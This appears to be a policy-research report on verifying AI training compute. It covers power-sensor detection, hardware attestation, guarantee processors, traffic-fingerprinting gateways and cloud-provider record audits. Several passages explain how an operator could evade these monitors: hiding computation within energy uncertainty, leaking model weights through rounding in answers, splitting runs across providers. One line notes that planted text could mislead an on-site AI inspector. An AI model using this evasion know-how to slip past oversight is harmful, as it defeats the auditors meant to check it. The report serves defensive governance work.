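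Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but also lowers detection. If two independent sensors each detect 90% of training and have a 1% false-alarm rate, requiring agreement lowers detection to 81% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. Real sensors are not fully independent, since an unusual but legitimate job could trigger both. It may be better to use a rack meter's readings to decide when to examine individual chips more closely.

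### Limiting the amount of hidden computation

Total energy use can also limit how much undeclared work took place, whether or not it had a recognisable rhythm. Suppose Merrow declares D operations. The most hidden work that could escape notice is roughly

[(e₂ − e₁)D + S] / e₃

- e₁ and e₂ are the lowest and highest amounts of energy that one declared operation could plausibly use.
- S is the uncertainty in the energy used for cooling and other overheads.
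- e₃ is the lowest amount of energy that one hidden operation could use.

The energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and the values in the calculation. If a declared operation could use 1.5 to 2 picojoules and a hidden one only 1, Merrow could hide half as many operations as it declared, even if the auditor knew the overheads exactly. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the chips have left.

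Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They expressed the hidden work as a share of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The table applies their results to Merrow's 20,000 chips, which can perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, assuming that newer chips behave like the A100.

| Situation | Hidden work as a share of capacity | Equivalent at Merrow |
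|---|---|---|
| Worst-case limit from power alone | 116% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Amount hidden in a test schedule | At least 41% | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Limit with the strictest additional checks | 5.9% | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |

The worst case exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format. Only the last figure is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it requires the auditor to re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. Auditors can still use electricity records to catch a crude lie, such as declaring a 60-day run as a 13-day one, but the records are much less useful against an operator that plans its energy use carefully.

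### Other work that resembles training

Kimpson and colleagues' detector finds any regular rhythm, whether or not training causes it. Scientific software that repeats the same calculation can produce a rhythm similar to training's, as can a large batch of inference jobs. An A100's own power controller produced a cycle every two to three seconds when the load varied. An auditor could keep a list of such rhythms for each data center, as researchers searching for gravitational waves do for their instruments. But training whose rhythm matched one on the list could then go undetected.

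Detectors that learn from examples can fail on workloads that differ from those examples. Kimpson rebuilt two detectors from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on his own. The detector whose examples included disguised training caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also classified all of the permitted prompt processing as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt processing but completely missed one of the three runs.

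Kimpson's monitor does not need to recognise training, but it flags any undeclared work. Its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip did undeclared non-AI calculations. Those alarms would be correct if the rule required Merrow to declare everything its chips did, but they would be false alarms if the rule covered only AI training. In that case, a data center that rents chips to scientists might be impossible to monitor this way.

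### Reinforcement learning and less synchronised training

The four experiments included no reported test of reinforcement learning, which can spend most of its time generating text. A monitor would probably record long periods that resemble inference, with bursts of training between them.

Sensors on the chips might well catch the bursts, since they monitor for weight updates. But an auditor who counted only the flagged time would greatly underestimate the size of the run. If 85% of the work was generation, 1,000 flagged chip-hours could belong to a run of about 6,700 chip-hours. Some developers also generate the text on separate chips, and those chips might appear to be serving customers. Network traffic could help tell the two apart, because the text would go back to the training chips and not to customers.

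Many ordinary training runs may also have steps too slow to detect with the simulated building meter. The first stage of *EngGPT2* averaged about one step every nine seconds, but Kimpson and colleagues searched only for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. The work within a long step may have a faster rhythm, but they did not test whether the detector would find it. The auditor could search for slower cycles by using longer frames.

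Their simulation also excluded training in which the chips do not wait for each other at every step. Such training has a weaker shared rhythm and is easier to spread over several sites. Sensors on individual chips depend less on that rhythm, so they may work better, but none of the experiments tested them on such a run.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm does not prove that a violation occurred, or even that a new model exists, because Kimpson's monitor also flagged a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded every weight update. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

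At Merrow, an investigation could proceed like this:

1. The monitoring system automatically saves the raw readings from before, during and after the alarm. Merrow must keep the job logs and any model files from the same period.
2. The auditor checks whether a faulty sensor, power equipment or a known kind of work could have caused the alarm, and whether nearby chips showed the same pattern.
3. Merrow identifies the job and explains any difference from its declaration. It might have updated its software or moved work from a broken server.
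4. Merrow runs the job again on the same chips while the auditor watches. If the readings match and the job is permitted, the auditor can add it to the reference recordings.
5. If they do not match, the auditor inspects the machines, interviews the staff who were on duty and repeats part of the declared computation.

The auditor should start with alarms that last a long time or affect many chips at once. Thirty seconds of computation on one chip could not produce a large model, but repeated alarms on the same 3,000 chips might be part of a training run near the EU threshold. The auditor should also investigate a few randomly chosen short alarms, so that an operator cannot assume short alarms will be ignored.

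If Merrow cannot explain an alarm, the auditor can add the chip-hours involved to its total of unaccounted chip-hours. Merrow would be in breach if that total exceeded the rule's tolerance. The rule should also set a deadline for Merrow's explanation, because the evidence may not last.

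## Auditing without exposing secrets or relying on the operator's chips

To investigate an alarm or replay part of Model A's training, the auditor needs Merrow's weights, data and code. Merrow has good reasons to refuse, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the data may include customers' private conversations. The auditor, for its part, worries that the most detailed evidence about a training run comes from the chips that carried it out, which Merrow owns and whose software it controls.

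Nuclear inspectors face both problems when they want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one solution, called CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from the object on simple hardware that both sides can inspect and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. But after three decades of trying, researchers have built only very basic chips that two rival states would both trust, and checking a training run takes far more computing than checking a radiation reading.

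The table compares three designs for doing the same with AI.

| Design | What the auditor learns | What the two sides must trust | What someone must still build | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the AI chips | A signed statement of what ran, or a test result | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Support for the largest models, and better physical protection | On sale, with limits |
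| Separate "guarantee processors" in sealed enclosures | A signed statement that the developer followed a rule | An open design and the enclosure | The processor, the enclosure and the software that checks the rule | Mostly a design |
| Network recording and repeated computation | Fingerprints of all traffic, and a verdict on random samples | Simple optical parts, their own computers and the guards | Recorders and an isolated room of computers | A design, a simulation and a small pilot |

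### Security features inside the chips

The two most important features are secure boot and confidential computing. With secure boot, a chip checks the signature on its basic software and runs only software that an approved party has signed. Confidential computing isolates a program while it runs, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its data. An inspector can use attestation to confirm a chip's identity and check which program it has loaded. To attest to the program, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with its secret key.

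Merrow could use these features to let the auditor test Model A without handing it over:

1. The auditor writes a test program. Merrow reads the code to make sure it will reveal only the agreed result.
2. A chip loads the program in isolation and signs its fingerprint.
3. Both sides check the signature. Merrow then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, which only that program can decrypt.
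4. The program runs the test, and the chip signs the result.

Merrow never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare the model for them. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

A chip could also certify that particular code and data produced a particular set of weights. Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such certificates. A certificate would help Merrow satisfy a deployment condition for Model A. It would help much less with a coverage rule, because Merrow could certify one training run and leave another uncertified. Baker and colleagues suggest using secure boot to make chips log everything they do, but the software would have to recognise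 weights and data that a developer had disguised, and nobody has solved that problem.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, and Google and Huawei have built or announced their own versions. In early 2025, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current versions are still generally impractical for training or running the most powerful models at scale, because the weights occupy several terabytes. Merrow's 400-billion-parameter model and its running averages take up 4 terabytes during training, while a server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory.

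People with physical access to the hardware have defeated some of these protections, and weaknesses also turn up without such access. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software, but not those in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, Merrow would pay $600 million to replace its 20,000 H100s.

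How much this matters depends on who is auditing whom. A regulator auditing an ordinary domestic company may be willing to rely on Nvidia's signature, especially if inspectors can visit and look for tampering. A Chinese auditor would have no reason to trust an American chip designer that the US government could pressure, and an American auditor would feel the same about Huawei.

Attestation also relies on digital signatures, and anyone who could forge a signature could forge the statement. Petrie and Aarne warn that advances in quantum computing, which AI could speed up, might break the signatures that devices rely on. They recommend methods designed to resist quantum computers.

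Auditors therefore need a plan for replacing signature methods. This could be difficult on chips already in use, because manufacturers store some start-up code in memory that nobody can edit. Until then, an auditor can keep its own dated copies of signed statements, so that a statement forged later would not match them.

### Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

An AI chip is too complicated, and too full of trade secrets, for outsiders to check thoroughly. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a smaller "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip to monitor its work, check whether that work follows an agreed rule, and sign a certificate. The guarantee processor's design would be public, and outsiders could scan randomly chosen processors to confirm that they matched it. A secure enclosure around both chips would show whether anyone had tampered with them.

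The processor would ideally sit on the path of data into and out of the AI chip, so that the operator could not give the processor a false account. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for it. Server owners can already fit cards from different manufacturers, and the data that chips in different servers exchange during training passes through the card. But the largest cloud companies have built their own networking and encryption around their existing cards, and replacing these would be costly.

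Petrie and Aarne give an example that would suit a compute threshold. Each guarantee processor lists how many operations every chip has contributed to the data it holds, and attaches the list to any data it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would count its own operations twice and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, it gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange.

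This would be much better than estimating training compute from Merrow's records if each processor could count its own chip's operations accurately. Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle because it might have been produced by earlier training. The processor would fingerprint that data, and the developer would have to explain its origin or wait before using it. If the rule capped runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages.

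The full design has 25 requirements. Among other things, the system should:

- support promises about future work as well as records of past work;
- keep the developer's secrets on the device;
- accept new rules only when enough of the agreed parties have signed them;
- work with different kinds of AI chip;
- be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable increase in data-center costs at 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% if it had high-level support.

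Guaranteeing that a chip will never break a rule requires the most from the enclosure, which has to disable the chip before an intruder can get around the processor. Auditing past training only requires the enclosure to reveal tampering. The ability to disable chips would also give whoever controls the rules power over other people's computers, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement. An auditor applying a coverage rule or a deployment condition does not need this ability.

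Companies already sell sealed processors for banks and other users of cryptography. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest US security rating, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost they could not estimate. AI chips are harder to enclose because one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting in tools.

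Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects, which they expect to cost $10 million to $100 million in total. Their estimates for the separate tasks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years or more, not counting the work of combining the parts. They thought the system could be deployed within two to four years if the parts fitted existing servers easily, which would mean between 2027 and 2029 for a project that began when they published. If chip makers had to build the system into new designs, it would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips displaced the older ones in frontier AI development.

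Funding in 2025 was at the bottom of the range they had in mind. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider set of hardware mechanisms. A prototype that measures a chip's power use existed by then, but it is far from a processor that can follow a training run across thousands of chips. Large-scale use by the 2027 target now looks out of reach.

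### Following one job through a low-trust audit

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes to let each side use its own chips instead of trying to build one that both sides trust. It assumes the two sides are rival states with the best hackers in the world. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and its author, Naci Cankaya, published it partly to invite corrections.

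The design records everything that crosses the boundary of a group of servers and checks random samples later. Suppose a customer sends Model A a question:

1. The question reaches Merrow's servers through a network cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A recorder on the cable, called a network tap, sees both as part of a stream of data.
2. The tap computes fingerprints of small groups of data packets. It does not interpret their contents.
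3. The fingerprints travel to the auditor by optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than two strands of glass fused together, gives Merrow an identical copy.
4. Merrow computes the same fingerprints from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the original data and notes which fingerprints belong to which job.
5. Perhaps months later, the auditor picks some fingerprints at random. The request enters an isolated room at Merrow's site over a link that carries data in only one direction.
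6. Merrow supplies the question, the answer, the model's weights and the settings it used.
7. The room contains at least three separate computer systems. Merrow trusts one, the auditor trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each checks that the data match the fingerprints, runs the question through the model again and compares the answers.
8. Each system then checks whether the job followed the rule, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
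9. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see exactly what it contains.

Merrow fails the check outright if it cannot produce data that match a fingerprint. If the repeated answer differs, Merrow may have lied about the job, but a wrong setting or a technical fault could also be the cause, so the auditor investigates. If the three systems disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the auditor also investigates. A dishonest auditor could cause a disagreement to send out one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

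The auditor's system needs fast AI chips to repeat the work, and it may have to use chips the auditor does not trust. Cankaya proposes giving the fast chip the question but not Merrow's answer. A small, simple device that the auditor trusts holds the answer and makes the comparison. A compromised chip cannot copy an answer it does not have, so it has to do the calculation.

The comparison works only if repeating the computation honestly gives exactly the same result. Merrow would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has shown with a 4-billion-parameter model that software can reproduce a chip's rounding from such a record, though he did not design that software for speed.

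Deciding whether a job followed a rule can take judgment, for example if the rule bans certain uses of a model. Cankaya suggests using an AI inspector on site. In one existing scheme, an AI auditor reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each reply reveals at most two bits of information. The files could contain text written to mislead the inspector, and researchers still have to measure how often that would work.

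The draft sets a cost target but doesn't estimate the actual cost. The whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For Merrow's chips, at $30,000 each, that means less than $60 million, and ideally less than $6 million. The draft also calls for deployment within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make.

Much of the security comes from people and buildings. Guards or cameras have to watch who enters, sensors have to listen for hidden radio signals, and inspectors have to check the cables. The design therefore works only for hardware that inspectors can reach. An auditor checking a private company could probably skip some of the precautions meant for rival states.

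### Fingerprinting a whole cluster's traffic

Fingerprints alone would not stop Merrow from sending out the results of undeclared work, because it could hide them in details of the traffic that nobody can check afterwards, such as the exact timing of packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway to remove these hiding places. The gateway replaces arbitrary numbers in the packet labels with random ones, releases packets on a fixed schedule, and then fingerprints the contents.

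Neither side can choose the random numbers. Merrow's device and the auditor's device each commit to a secret number before either reveals its number, and the gateway combines the two. If at least one side picks its number at random, the combination is random.

So far the gateway exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that 100,000 chips answering customers at full capacity would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, some 8,000 times as much. Dedicated hardware should be able to keep up, since a programmable chip that costs about $4,000 has room for enough fingerprinting circuits to process 410 gigabits (51 gigabytes) per second. Other researchers have built a device that cleans packet labels at 100 gigabits per second. A small team of engineers is expected to need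 a few months to build a demonstration gateway, with parts costing less than their labor.

The operator also has to store the traffic. A year's output from 100,000 chips would fill about 1,260 petabytes in the worst case, and the hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. By the same calculation, Merrow would pay about €4.5 million. Compression and more efficient packaging could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

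The fingerprints could give away secrets if each one covered too little text. An auditor could compute the fingerprints of all 200,000 or so tokens that a model can produce and look for matches. In a month, an auditor with one specialised chip could guess sensible phrases of up to about seven tokens. Fingerprinting packets in groups of a hundred would solve the problem.

The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. Because repeated computation tolerates small rounding differences, a dishonest operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Merrow's smaller cluster would need about 19 days to leak a model the size of Model A, if it controlled every answer. Exact repetition would close the gap. DeepSeek published software for this in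 April 2026, and it reportedly slows computation much less than Gensyn's training software does.

The gateway also does not stop hidden training. It makes the resulting model hard to move out of the data center, but Merrow could still use it inside. To detect the training, an auditor would have to record the traffic between the chips, which is far heavier than the traffic through the gateway, or use other evidence such as power readings.

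Another possibility is to erase any hidden data between jobs. The auditor would fill all of a server's memory with random data, then request pieces from random positions and give the server too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. Correct, timely answers would show that the memory had no room left for undeclared weights. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and the solid-state drives several hours. The engineering company Amodo is running early experiments. Its one-rack pilot, which records network traffic and repeats computations, is closer to a working version of the main design.

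### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues assume that any single method may fail, so they propose six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four of the auditor's questions on its own. They gave no dates for when the layers would be ready, but compared how much work each one needed. The table lists their judgments from July 2025 alongside what has happened since.

| Layer | Assessment in 2025 | Progress by late 2026 |
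|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Already common, but probably possible to hack; might require new chips | Still limited for the largest models |
| Network taps | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | A simulated gateway and Amodo's one-rack pilot |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated computation | Could fit existing chips, but the methods are incomplete | Measurements on up to eight chips; exact replay of one small training run |
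| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Illinois and California protect some employees |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and familiar; results depend on how well people lie | The Illinois audit law does not mention them |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes; hard for other countries to check | Not public |

Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research advanced substantially. The experiments since then have narrowed some of the gaps, but nobody has run a complete technical layer in a working data center. *AViD Workshop 2026* also concludes that many of the methods are not ready to use at scale, although it describes stronger assurance as increasingly feasible.

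An auditor can therefore start soonest with the layers that rely on people. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, not counting most of the staff who build and maintain data centers. A company that wanted to hide a training run could restrict it to a few trusted employees, and it will need fewer as AI systems take over more of the engineering. But tampering with chips or sensors also takes people, any of whom might reveal it.

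The six layers are not fully independent. Network taps and power sensors both produce records that someone has to compare with Merrow's declared work, usually by repeating part of it on computers that Merrow cannot manipulate and the auditor cannot steal from. Baker and colleagues would have the auditor supply and guard those computers while Merrow controls the outer room, watches the operators and limits what leaves. If that arrangement failed, both layers would lose much of their value. It also makes sense to build this facility first, because the auditor could use it to replay training records before any taps or new sensors were ready.

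## Auditing training done on rented or remote computers

A guarded room of trusted computers works only if the data center's operator cooperates. When Merrow rents its chips, the operator is another company, often in another country, and the evidence about a training run is split among several owners and legal systems.

### A training run involving four countries

Merrow, which is based in country A, trained Model B on 3,000 rented chips in country B, which admits no foreign inspectors. The compute provider, an invented company called Corvane, has its headquarters in country C and leases its space in country B from a local landlord. Merrow now wants to sell the model in country D.

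| Who | Where | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Merrow | Country A | Weights, training data, code and training record |
| Landlord | Country B | Electricity readings, the lease, entry logs and camera footage |
| Corvane | Head office in country C, chips in country B | The customer's identity, invoices, serial numbers, and logs of which customer had which chips |
| Merrow's customers | Country D | Contracts and the answers the model gave them |

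Country A can order Merrow to hand over the training record and can question its engineers. It has no power over Corvane or the landlord unless they do business there.

Country B can send its own inspectors into the building and collect power readings and entry logs, but it may not want to spend money on this for a foreign company's model.

Country C can demand any records that Corvane's head office controls, even if Corvane stores them abroad. In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 gives criminal investigators this power over providers under US jurisdiction. But country B could forbid Corvane's local staff from sending the records, so Corvane would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

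Country D can test the model and refuse to let Merrow sell it until Merrow supplies enough evidence. It cannot compel anyone in the other three countries to cooperate.

Whether the hardware is accessible depends on whose auditor wants to examine it. All four countries can learn the address from the rental contract, but only country B's inspectors can legally enter. For auditors from the other countries, the hardware fails the second of the three tests of accessibility. A coverage rule in country A would therefore not apply to Model B, and a deployment condition in country D would keep the model off the market. A rule has to specify which auditors count, because if lawmakers in country A wrote only "accessible to an auditor", Merrow and the regulator could each interpret the phrase in their own favor.

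Country D could accept an inspection by country B's own officials, but it would then depend on their competence and honesty, much as it would if an international body certified country B's regulator. Or it could combine the training record from country A with Corvane's invoices from country C. These would show what Merrow said it trained and how many chips it paid for, but nobody independent would have counted the chips or measured what they were doing.

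Country D would also have to ask early, because Corvane may routinely delete old logs. Some governments already require communications companies to keep records of customers' activity for a fixed period. A similar requirement for compute providers would preserve invoices and logs for auditors.

The investigation of the Singapore company Megaspeed shows that one computing arrangement can involve several countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies using chips in Southeast Asian data centers, some of them in Malaysia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce began investigating in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. A month later, its agents carried out on-site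 checks of Megaspeed with Singapore's police. The US government could get the seller's records under its own law, but it worked with Singapore to inspect the buyer.

### The provider as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Compute providers have information about their customers that a regulator would otherwise have to find out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving these providers four roles in regulating the most powerful AI systems.

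**Securer.** The provider protects the model, its data and the data center against theft and attack. For an auditor, this includes protecting evidence such as Corvane's logs, which nobody could rely on if an intruder could alter them.

As a **record keeper**, the provider stores basic information about how much computing each customer used. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate step, in which the provider gives the government some of this information because a law requires it.

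As a verifier, the provider confirms who its customers are and checks some of their claims about their work, such as whether a training run crossed a reporting threshold or whether a deployed model has the necessary licence.

**Enforcer.** The provider limits or cuts off computing power for customers who break the rules. Under a deployment condition, Corvane could refuse to run Model B for users in country D. A mistake could harm a hospital or bank that depended on the model, so the rule would need a notice period and a way to appeal.

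Other industries already work this way. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records of them and deny some of them boarding. Banks have similar duties under anti-money-laundering rules.

Heim and colleagues deliberately focus their proposal on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers, not on the buildings. That suits a rule based on total compute, but an auditor enforcing a rule about accessible hardware also needs to know where each job ran. Corvane might have data centers in five countries and move jobs between them when one is full, while its invoices name only a broad region. Corvane's records would have to include the site where each job ran, and ideally the serial numbers of the chips.

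Providers also have reasons not to check their customers closely. If a chip-hour costs $2, Merrow's 90-day rental is worth about $13 million to Corvane. Some of the largest providers are partners of the developers they would have to check. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's collaboration with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Other companies train models in their own data centers, so they have no outside customer to identify. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover this internal use too, so that an AI company cannot avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. Such a company would be reporting on itself, so it would still need an outside auditor.

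### What a provider can tell without reading customers' data

Every provider has to know how many chips each customer used and for how long, because it charges for them. Merrow's 3,000 chips ran for 90 days, so its invoices show 6.48 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the training compute was at most 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the training compute was between 4.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

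That range includes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so an auditor cannot tell from the invoices alone whether the model crossed it. Measurements of chip utilisation would narrow the range. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Technical records also give clues about the type of work a customer is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work steadily for weeks and exchange a great deal of data with each other but little with the outside world. A chatbot exchanges small messages with many users, and demand typically rises and falls during the day. The provider can see these patterns from the volume and direction of the traffic, without reading its contents. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such data to recognise large training runs and measure their compute. They also say that without direct access to a customer's code and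 data, a provider cannot currently check what kind of data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

How much the provider can see depends on what it sells.

| Arrangement | What the provider can still record | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | Chip-hours, utilisation, power and traffic volumes | Little, apart from the content it chooses not to read |
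| Whole-machine rental | Chip-hours, power at the rack and traffic at the network switches | Trustworthy readings from inside the machine |
| Sale through a reseller | The reseller's chip-hours, power and traffic | The identity of the final customer |
| Encrypted workload | Chip-hours, power and traffic volumes | The content, even if a court orders the provider to reveal it |

A customer who rents a whole machine controls all its software, so they could falsify the chips' own reports of their activity. The provider still has the invoice and can put meters outside the machine. With these, it could calculate a reliable upper limit on how much computing the customer did, but it would be less certain how efficiently the customer used the chips.

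Encryption does not hide how much computing a training run uses, because an encrypted run needs as many chip-hours as an unencrypted one. A customer could send meaningless traffic to make training look like a public service, but this would not reduce the number of chips on its bill. Encryption mainly prevents the provider from checking what the work is for. Heim and colleagues think further research could let customers use confidential computing, the encrypted processing discussed earlier, to prove such details without revealing their data.

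Resale is a bigger problem. If Corvane rents 3,000 chips to a reseller that divides them among 50 customers, Corvane's records list one large customer instead of 50 smaller ones. A developer can also rent from several resellers, so that no provider sees a large customer. Corvane could require its resellers to identify their customers and keep the same records it does, but someone would have to check that they had done so.

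Records that distinguish only "training" from "inference" could also put most of a reinforcement-learning run under inference, so an auditor who relies on the provider's classification should check the total chip-hours too.

### Checking who the customer is

A provider needs more than a name and a credit card to identify a customer that is renting thousands of chips. Banks have long experience with "know your customer" checks, which a compute provider could adapt as follows:

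1. The provider sets a size above which full checks apply, such as 500 chips, so that students and small companies can still open accounts quickly.
2. The customer gives its legal name, registration number and address, and the provider compares them with an official company register.
3. The provider traces who owns and controls the company, up to the ultimate parent. It treats companies under common control as one customer.
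4. It checks who is paying. A payment from an unrelated company in a third country calls for an explanation.
5. The customer states what kind of work it plans, whether it will resell any of the computing power, and where it will deploy any resulting model.
6. The provider compares the customer, its owners and its directors with government lists of restricted companies and people.
7. It repeats the checks if the customer suddenly uses far more chips, changes owner, or starts logging in from unexpected countries.

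The third step is usually the hardest. A company can have genuine registration papers and still act for someone else, and some countries do not publish who owns their companies. The provider also identifies the account holder rather than the person using the account, so an employee of a legitimate customer could share the login with an outsider.

These checks are useful because they connect a large amount of computing to a real organisation that the auditor can question, but they provide no information about safety. The information about resale and deployment is particularly useful for a deployment condition, because the auditor can compare a statement made before the run with what the developer says later.

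### Auditing the provider's records

The auditor still has to find out whether Corvane's records are complete. In a compute provisioning audit, the auditor checks that the provider has accounted for all the computing power it supplied and assigned it to the right customers.

1. The auditor obtains a chip count for each data center, from an inspection if possible, and works out the total chip-hours available.
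2. Corvane supplies its logs of which account had which chips, along with invoices and records of internal use, repairs and idle time. The auditor subtracts these from the total, as it would for Merrow's own data center, and investigates what is left.
3. The auditor picks chip-hours at random and traces each one to an account, an invoice, a payment and an identified company.
4. It follows resold chips to the final customer and counts each chip-hour only once.
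5. It adds up each customer's use and compares the total with the rule's threshold and the developer's own declaration.

Suppose Corvane has 30,000 chips, which supply 64.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. Customers paid for 55 million, Corvane used 4 million itself, and 5 million went to repairs or idle time. The remaining 800,000 chip-hours equal about 370 chips running for the whole period. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold.

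Sampling chip-hours at random, rather than accounts, makes large customers more likely to be picked. If Corvane had attributed Merrow's 3,000 chips to an invented company, the false entry would cover 10% of the available chip-hours, and 30 random picks would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If accounts were sampled instead, the false account might be one of thousands.

Hours recorded as "internal use" or "idle" need particular attention because the auditor can't check them against a customer's invoices. The auditor could compare the idle hours with the landlord's electricity readings, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. For internal use, the auditor would need the same job logs that a developer training on its own chips has to provide.

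To find a customer's total use, the auditor adds up the earlier hardware estimate across all providers and types of chip:

U = Σ 3,600 × h × r × u

Here h is the number of chip-hours the customer used, excluding any it resold, r is the peak speed and u is the utilisation.

The sum has to include every account belonging to companies under common control. It is an upper limit on the customer's training compute, because some of the computing may have gone to inference or failed experiments. If the auditor does not know u, it can use 60% for a cautious estimate, but this will wrongly put some honest customers over a threshold.

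### A run split among three providers

Suppose a rule requires each provider to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Merrow rents 3,000 chips from each of three providers, including Corvane, and runs them all at 40% utilisation.

| Provider | Chip-hours in 90 days | Compute (FLOP) | Over the reporting line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | 6.48 million | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Second provider | 6.48 million | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
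| Third provider | 6.48 million | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All three | 19.44 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes, nearly three times over |

None of the providers has broken the rule or has enough information to notice the total. A regulator that received records from all three could add up Merrow's use immediately, if the providers had all identified Merrow the same way. If one had rented to a subsidiary with a different name, the regulator would also need the ownership information from the customer checks.

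The combined total would not prove that Merrow did a single training run. Merrow might have been running three smaller projects or comparing providers. To find out, the auditor could ask for the training records and look at traffic between the sites, because chips training the same model have to exchange results.

If Merrow had rented from the providers one after another, even the pooled records would have shown only 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in every 90-day period, which is below the threshold. The regulator would have had to add up its use over a longer period, such as a year. The only connection between the three stages might be the transfer of a checkpoint, which takes less than an hour over a 10-gigabit link even if the checkpoint is 4 terabytes.

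A regulator could try to avoid pooling by lowering each provider's reporting threshold. To stop a customer from using 10²⁵ FLOP unnoticed across n providers, the threshold has to be 10²⁵/n FLOP. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for three providers and 5 × 10²³ for 20. The lower figure is about 350,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $700,000 at $2 an hour. Many ordinary business customers spend that much, so the regulator would receive many reports about work unrelated to frontier AI.

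Pooled records would reduce companies' privacy even though they contain no customer data, because they would show how much each company spends on computing, when it starts a large project and which providers it is negotiating with. A rival would pay well for such a database, and a foreign intelligence service might try to steal it.

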